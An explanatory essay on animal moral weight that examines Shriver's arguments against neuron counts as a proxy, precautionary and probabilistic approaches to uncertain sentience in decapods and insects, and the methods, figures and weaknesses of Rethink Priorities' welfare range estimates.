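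One reader of Shriver's summary of the report, Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, replied that these other factors probably increase with neuron count, so the count could still predict processing power quite well. That is plausible, and Shriver accepts that adding neurons tends to increase processing power. But this doesn't support a link between intelligence and moral weight. We don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person in pain can take comfort in knowing that the pain will soon end.

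A larger brain might also contain more conscious subsystems, each with feelings that the animal as a whole can't report. Another reader imagined two robots in a room. One likes the dark and runs on 1,000 servers that all do the same calculations, and the other likes the light and runs on a single server. The reader thought you should turn off the light when you leave, because the first robot's experience happens 1,000 times.

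People who take subsystems seriously argue, usually without claiming that they are likely, that even a small chance of so much extra experience should dominate the decision. Shriver answers that other unlikely possibilities could favour the opposite decision just as strongly. He also points out that consciousness researchers commonly rely on people's reports to distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones, which makes little sense if the brain is full of experiences that nobody can report. This counts against the subsystem view, though reports could hardly reveal such experiences if they existed.

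Shriver finds no general pattern in brain scans to support the idea that more neurons make experiences more intense. One study appears to support it: people with a thicker primary somatosensory cortex were more sensitive to painful heat and cold. But researchers often find that chronic pain goes with less brain volume in regions associated with pain.

MacAskill gives a more philosophical reason. He suggests that because pain comes from the activity of certain neurons, it shouldn't matter whether they belong to one human or four hundred chickens. This would follow if each neuron contributed its own share of the pain. Shriver asks us to imagine moving a neuron from a pain circuit to a pleasure circuit, where it receives signals and fires exactly as before. Nothing in the neuron itself ties it to pain, so adding one is no reason to expect more suffering.

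Shriver uses a thought experiment to answer the possible objection that extra neurons increase how much the whole brain can feel, whether good or bad. He imagines a small network that turns inputs into an output, then replaces one direct connection with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but produces the same output as before for each input. It would be strange if it also had 62.5 per cent more moral weight, and no observation of its behaviour could confirm that it did.

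Shriver acknowledges the response that the extra neurons in real animals probably do something, because evolution tends to eliminate useless neurons and developing brains prune redundant ones. This is a good defence of neuron counts, since a proxy only has to work for animals that exist. But the extra neurons might control a bigger body or sharpen the animal's eyesight, and neither would obviously make its pain worse.

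You could consistently think that the robot's 1,000 servers matter and the chain of five extra neurons doesn't, even though both add hardware without changing behaviour. The servers repeat the whole process that produces the robot's experience, while the extra neurons only lengthen one connection. To show that a human brain is like the servers, a defender of neuron counts would need evidence that the brain runs its pain processing many times over, and a large number of neurons is not evidence of that.

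Extra neurons could also allow an animal to distinguish more finely between good and bad experiences. According to the philosopher Henry Shevlin, the new gradations might fit between the old extremes, like millimetre marks on a ruler, or they might push the extremes further apart. Only the second possibility would give the animal a larger welfare range, and Shriver sees no particular reason to expect it.

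Sentience may still require a minimum number of neurons, since feeling pain probably requires some representation of the body, some way of registering intensity and some connection to behaviour, all of which take neurons. Shriver accepts this, but if these abilities are what matter, he would rather test for them directly, and bees would do much better on such tests than on a neuron count.

### Why brain activity does not rank people

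Rainville found that activity in a person's cingulate rises with the unpleasantness of pain. Shriver's general argument against the neuron-count proxy is that this finding doesn't show that a brain with more neurons in such regions can produce more pain. Pain researchers don't use scans to compare pain even between two humans, because one person's pain of 8 out of 10 can look very different in the scanner from another's.

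Wager's results fit this. The signature did best when it only had to identify which of two scans of the same person was taken during greater pain. That test does not require brain activity to have the same scale in everyone, or people to use the pain ratings in the same way.

How neurons work also gives reason to doubt that pain scales with the number of active neurons. A neuron fires when its inputs push it past a threshold, and those inputs differ greatly in strength. One might make it fire every time and another only 10 per cent of the time, while inhibitory inputs make firing less likely. A brain could therefore trigger the same escape response with many active neurons or very few. Evolution favours animals that respond appropriately to injury, and Shriver sees no reason why that should require a fixed amount of pain per neuron.

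This is a strong argument against inferring the intensity of pain from a neuron count. It is weaker against the claim that very large differences in neuron count between species are some evidence about pain intensity. Neuron counts vary much less among healthy people than between humans and chickens, so a real but loose relationship could go undetected in humans. Shriver's evidence shows that nobody has found such a relationship, but it does not quite show that none exists.

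### What Shriver concedes and what defenders answer

Shriver still thinks neuron counts should contribute to a combined measure, alongside evidence about what animals can do. Rethink Priorities later built such a measure. Economists who measure welfare usually leave animals out, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. If a pig has any welfare at all, a weight based on neuron counts is very likely closer to the truth than zero. Shriver also wants to allow for the possibility that similar pains matter equally in all species, as Peter Singer's remark that "in suffering, the animals are our equals" may suggest.

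The summary's title states that neuron counts shouldn't be used, but Shriver concludes only that they shouldn't be used alone. One reader asked how he got from "imperfect" to "shouldn't be used", and he defends only the weaker claim in the text.

The best argument for using neuron counts is probably that they are practical. A reader who wanted governments to include animals in cost-benefit analyses pointed out to Rethink Priorities that neuron counts are available for almost any species, while tests of learning or self-recognition are not. The reply suggested the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what is typical for its body size. But Shriver says his objections also apply to this measure. He notes in his report that capuchin monkeys score higher on it than gorillas, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

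Neuron counts are also less available than they seem. The published fish counts that animal advocates used came from tiny species such as guppies and zebrafish. One online calculator gave a three-kilogram salmon the same number of neurons as a zebrafish weighing less than a gram.

Another defender found that neuron counts predict the Moral Weight Project's own results rather well. The welfare ranges in the project's book, Fischer's *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), are roughly proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 0.188. Welfare ranges therefore rise much more slowly with neuron count than in the original proposal, so the 390-fold difference in neurons between humans and chickens becomes about a threefold difference in welfare range.

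A researcher who had studied how people value different animals replied that a good fit between neuron counts and people's judgements might mean little. In the researcher's study, cortical neuron counts had predicted those judgements very well, but so had total brain size and the encephalization quotient. With only a few species that differ in almost everything, many measures will appear to work. Separating them would require more species whose rankings differ between measures, such as birds that have many neurons in small brains.

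## Uncertain cases: invertebrates, decision rules and the welfare range estimates

Neither behaviour nor any brain measurement has settled whether lobsters or ants can suffer, but people already boil lobsters alive and have to decide whether to go on doing it. In his 2020 chapter, Shriver distinguishes three ways of using evidence about sentience in such decisions:

- On a precise account, you use the best theory you have to draw a line between sentient and insentient species.
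- On a precautionary account, you protect a group of animals once you have one credible marker of sentience for it.
- On a probabilistic account, you give each animal a weight that depends on how likely it is to be sentient.

### One credible marker

Varner's list can be used to sort species precisely into sentient and insentient. Shriver worries mainly about the consequences of drawing the line in the wrong place. When he wrote, regulations in the United States protected only vertebrates, and if lobsters feel pain, drawing the line there permits a vast amount of suffering.

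The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy, where it means that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before taking cost-effective steps against serious damage. In 2017 the philosopher Jonathan Birch adapted it to animals. Under his rule, the law should protect a whole order of animals once sound experiments provide statistically significant evidence that any one species in it shows a single credible marker of sentience. Crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimp all belong to one order, the decapods, so good evidence from a single species of crab would be enough to protect them all.

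Birch found that evidence in Robert Elwood's research. Elwood and his colleagues gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were more likely to leave a shell if it was a kind they liked less. A simple reflex should not depend on how good the shell is. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, which researchers call a motivational trade-off.

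Shriver accepts that this approach will sometimes protect animals that feel nothing, and that the fishing industry could call its costs a serious harm. He still thinks that treating a sentient animal as insentient is usually a much worse mistake. He also thinks protection doesn't have to wait for neuroscience. If a lobster normally avoided a harmful stimulus but put up with it for a reward, and painkillers changed that trade-off in the expected way, this could be enough to justify protecting it without any study of its brain.

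Shriver rejects a bare response to opioids as sufficient evidence of sentience, even on a precautionary account. Some people infer that if an animal stops reacting to a harmful stimulus after a dose of morphine, its earlier reaction came from pain. But peripheral nerves also have opioid receptors, so an opioid can weaken a reflex without changing anything in the brain. Shriver leaves room for a stricter marker that requires the drug to act on brain systems. His imaginary lobster would also be better evidence than a weakened reflex, because the painkiller changes a choice.

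Shriver thinks that precise accounts should never be used to decide policy directly, but that people who search for the correct theory improve the other two approaches by finding out which markers don't work.

### Decapods and insects since 2020

British law has moved towards Birch's rule. After Birch led a review of the evidence for the government, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covered all decapods, vertebrates and cephalopods, but not insects. The Act set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect the welfare of these animals. It doesn't ban any way of killing a lobster. In December 2025 the government went further in its animal welfare strategy for England, where it called live boiling an unacceptable way to kill decapods and promised guidance. Since 2018, Switzerland has required cooks to stun lobsters before killing them.

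The evidence on insects has grown, however. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders, some heated to 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones held equally rich sugar water, but used the hot ones more as the sugar water in the cool ones became weaker. They relied on colours they had learned to associate with the feeders, so the choice probably involved the brain and was not just a reaction to heat on contact. By the standard Birch applied to Elwood's crabs, this trade-off is a credible marker of sentience.

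In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) replaces the single-marker rule with a more demanding test. An animal is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An animal that falls short is an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly change that and human activity affects the animal. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2025), he recommends that decision-makers ask which of these categories, if either, an animal belongs to, rather than whether it is sentient.

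The change matters most for farmed animals. Birch classes adult insects as sentience candidates but insect larvae only as investigation priorities, and farms kill many insects as larvae. He also classes the decapod suborder that includes crabs, lobsters and crayfish as candidates, but the suborder that includes penaeid shrimp, which make up most farmed shrimp, as investigation priorities. His 2017 rule would have protected both suborders because of Elwood's studies of crabs. Rethink Priorities still applies that rule to shrimp, although few studies have tested shrimp for sentience and some commentators doubt the positive results.

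Birch suggests some protection even for investigation priorities: companies should need a licence to farm them, and should have to follow a welfare code to get it. For candidates, he considers it proportionate to ban slaughter methods that needlessly prolong suffering, including boiling without stunning. He wants citizens' panels to debate such measures, because scientific evidence alone can't determine how much cost is reasonable.

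### Choosing whom to save from a fire

Precaution helps little when protecting some animals means abandoning others. Shriver imagines a fire at a research facility in which you have time to save only one group: 10 cows, 15 chickens, 50 fish or 70 ants. Each animal you saved would live for another two months in reasonable comfort.

Suppose your preferred theory says that consciousness requires a feedback loop between the cortex and the thalamus, and you conclude that cows and chickens are sentient but fish and ants are not. You would save the chickens, and if the theory is wrong about fish, 35 more animals would die than necessary. You would make the same choice even if there were 5,000 fish. If you instead counted every animal equally once it had a single credible marker, you might save the ants even if the evidence for the other animals were far stronger.

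On a probabilistic account you multiply the number of animals by the chance that they are sentient. Shriver uses made-up chances:

| Animals | Number | Chance of sentience | Expected number of sentient animals saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Chickens | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Fish | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Ants | 70 | 10% | 7 |

The calculation therefore favours saving the fish. The ants would overtake them if their chance of sentience were above 30/70, or about 43 per cent, which is not outlandish. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives Rethink Priorities' later estimates for many species, which average 30 per cent for ants and 45 per cent for salmon and carp. With those numbers the fish and ants almost tie, at about 22.5 and 21.

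Shriver admits that nobody can say precisely how much a new finding, such as nociceptors in termites, should raise the chance that an animal is sentient. He thinks probabilistic accounts are more useful when the numbers of animals differ enormously. Farms in the United States kill about 200 times as many broiler chickens as cows, so a slightly lower chance that chickens are sentient makes little difference to the comparison. He recommends probabilistic accounts for trade-offs like these, and precautionary ones for basic legal protection.

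### From whether animals feel to how much

The fire example assumes that all the animals feel things equally intensely. If an ant's worst pain is a thousandth as bad as a cow's, even certainty that ants are sentient would not justify saving 70 of them instead of 10 cows. In *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, Buhler (2026) complains that advocates for small animals often offer evidence of sentience when they need evidence of its degree. Derek Shiller replied that a shrimp's small brain makes it more likely that shrimp feel nothing, but not much more likely that they have only faint feelings. He therefore thinks that anyone who accepts that shrimp are sentient should allow a reasonable chance that their feelings are strong, whereas Buhler would rather suspend judgement.

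Rethink Priorities used a list of markers of sentience to estimate whether each species feels anything, and a separate list of proxies to estimate its welfare range if it does. Some traits, such as the ability to navigate, are on both lists.

The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project team and wrote Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*. He credits Shriver and Jason Schukraft with much of the conceptual work. Shriver also wrote the report on neuron counts, but the acknowledgements don't credit him with the literature reviews or the simulations. Schukraft had argued in an earlier essay on invertebrates that no set of features is relevant to pain in every animal. He points out that an insect can't grimace because it has a hard exoskeleton, so the absence of a grimace isn't evidence about whether it is in pain.

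The team had no direct measure of how intense an animal's feelings are, so it began with theories of what valence is for. On one theory, good and bad feelings represent what helps or harms the animal. On another, they provide a common currency for comparing options, as when a crab weighs a shock against a good shell. On a third, they help animals learn. The team looked for traits connected with any of these functions and found over 90, including parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning, the ability to stop making a response that used to earn a reward.

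Specialists then searched the literature on 11 farmed species. Four are vertebrates (chickens, pigs, salmon and carp), and the rest are octopuses, three crustaceans (crabs, crayfish and shrimp) and three insects (silkworms, bees and black soldier flies). The specialists gave each species one of five ratings for each trait:

| Rating | Chance that the species has the trait |
|---|---|
| Likely no | 0–25% |
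| Lean no | Above 25% but below 50% |
| Unknown | 50% |
| Lean yes | Above 50% and up to 75% |
| Likely yes | Above 75% |

If nobody had studied a trait in a species, the team looked at its family and then at its order. They also checked that they had treated species consistently. In one case, they had rated honeybees "lean yes" and pigs "lean no" for transitive inference, which is working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C. They found that researchers had held pigs to a higher standard, and changed the pigs' rating to "lean yes".

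Duffy ran 10,000 simulations to turn the ratings into numbers. In each one, a computer picked a probability from the band for each trait and used it to decide at random whether the animal had that trait. Traits that the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), a journal article on the method, had suggested that a panel of experts could set such weights. Duffy then divided the animal's total by the human total, assuming that humans have every trait. On the simplest model, an animal with 40 points to a human's 100 would get a welfare range of 0.4. Other models transformed the totals, for example by cubing them.

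She then allowed a 28 per cent chance that an animal's flicker-fusion frequency matters. This is the fastest flicker that an animal can see as flicker rather than steady light, and it might indicate how many moments of experience fit into a second. Finally, she multiplied each welfare range by the animal's chance of sentience. If the animal with a range of 0.4 had a 50 per cent chance of being sentient, its final figure would be 0.2.

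### The estimates and their revision

Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, published the results in January of that year. Humans have a welfare range of 1, and the figures below include the adjustment for the chance of sentience:

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
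| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 |

The chickens' figure concerns how intense their feelings can be at one time. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, since people also live much longer. The estimates are meant for calculations like this one from Rethink Priorities. If a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and a cage-free barn reduces her suffering from half of the worst she can experience to a quarter, the improvement is a quarter of a tenth. Each year in the barn is then worth the same as 2.5 per cent of a healthy year of human life. This assumes that the best and worst possible experiences are equally far from neutral.

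The intervals are so wide that the medians can be misleading. The low ends for pigs and chickens come almost entirely from one model, which has a one-ninth weight and sets an animal's welfare range equal to its neuron count as a fraction of a human's. Without that model, the low end for pigs rises from 0.005 to about 0.2. The intervals also don't include uncertainty about the method itself.

Rethink Priorities calls its welfare range estimates placeholders and has more trust in broader claims. If the animals are sentient and welfare consists only of good and bad feelings, the team is 65 per cent confident that the nonhuman vertebrates have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of the human range, and 60 per cent confident that the invertebrates have welfare ranges within a factor of a hundred of those of the nonhuman vertebrates.

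Fischer has since said that the team stands behind only the figures in its 2024 book. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says that the basic method is the same but some of the numbers have changed. Readers who compared the two versions give the book's figures as about 0.44 for pigs and 0.40 for chickens, which are fairly close to the 2023 medians. They report much larger increases for some smaller animals. For shrimp they quote both 0.27 and 0.08. The difference is about what one would expect if the larger figure was calculated by assuming that shrimp are sentient and the smaller one by allowing for the chance that they are not. In that case, some of the apparent increases come from comparing different quantities.

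The method of combining models has also changed. In the discussion of Buhler's post, Vasco Grilo quotes the book as giving 60 per cent weight to a model that adds up traits, 30 per cent to a neurophysiological model and 10 per cent to an "equality model". The team had left the equality model out in 2023, partly because critics could accuse them of biasing the estimates in favour of animals. If that model gives every sentient animal the same welfare range as a human, it adds 0.1 to the average even for the simplest. Grilo objects that such weights are close to arbitrary. The choice of weight could easily affect the estimate for shrimp more than another decade of experiments on them.

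### Gaps in the evidence

Nobody has looked for many of the 90 traits in many of the species, especially emotional traits in invertebrates. The simulations treat an unknown trait as absent, which lowers the estimates for understudied animals. The team suspects that carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens largely for this reason.

The reviewers found very few studies showing that an animal lacks a trait. Researchers tend to look for abilities they expect to find, and journals prefer positive results. Rethink Priorities concedes that its estimates may therefore be too high. It would accept a discount of 25 to 50 per cent, but not 90 per cent, since further research will probably reveal more abilities. Unknown traits lower an animal's score, which biases the estimates in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. A well-studied animal such as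 the pig has few unknown traits, so the shortage of negative results may inflate its score more.

The ratings also record only whether an animal has a trait, although many traits come in degrees. A hen and a human parent both get credit for parental care. The team agrees this is crude, but says any attempt to measure the difference would probably introduce a bias in favour of humans. For reversal learning, at least, researchers could count how many trials an animal needs. The philosopher Heather Browning describes a deeper difficulty in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*. If two animals differ on an indicator of welfare, we can't determine from the measurements alone whether they differ in what they feel or only in how their feelings affect the indicator.

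Bees rank above salmon, which the team itself finds implausible. It replies that bees have impressive abilities, that people may be biased towards vertebrates, that the two intervals overlap heavily, and that it knows of no principled way to adjust the scores.

Duffy's report suggests that bees rank above salmon because of the starting probabilities of sentience. An earlier survey of the chance of sentience had included bees but not salmon, so the team gave salmon the same starting probability as crabs, and the evidence on salmon barely changed it. If the final estimates are divided by the chance of sentience, bees and salmon are about equal. If the team had given salmon the same chance of sentience as chickens, the salmon's estimate would be roughly twice the bees'. That would have been consistent with the team's earlier view, since Schukraft had described it as "already reasonably confident"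 that most fish feel morally significant pain. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that bees have more intense feelings than salmon.

### Evidence from incompatible theories

In 2020 Shriver complained that people who use probabilistic accounts tend to count too much evidence, because they include evidence from every theory that nobody has ruled out. Some of these theories contradict each other, so some of the evidence that guides their decisions must be irrelevant. He wrote this before the Moral Weight Project began, but the complaint seems to apply at least partly to its estimates.

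The three theories of what valence is for could all be true, since feelings could represent harm, help an animal choose and help it learn all at once. But the team included each trait because it bears on welfare ranges according to some theory of valence or some version of hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of good and bad feelings. If that theory or version is false, the trait may be irrelevant but still counts towards the total.

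Adding up traits also gives more influence to theories with longer lists. Suppose 60 traits matter on one theory and 30 on another, and an animal has 15 of the 60 and 24 of the 30. It scores 25 per cent on the first theory and 80 per cent on the second. If you think the theories are equally likely, the expected score is 52.5 per cent. Adding up the traits gives 39 out of 90, or 43 per cent, because the theory with twice as many traits gets twice the weight.

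Rethink Priorities has responded to a similar worry by saying that it could drop unhelpful proxies if it had an independent way to check its estimates, but that it has none and so prefers to include too many. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about a particular trait. But the team could partly fix the problem of unequal lists without such a check, by scoring each theory separately and stating how likely it thinks each one is. Those probabilities would still be guesses, but readers could replace them with their own.
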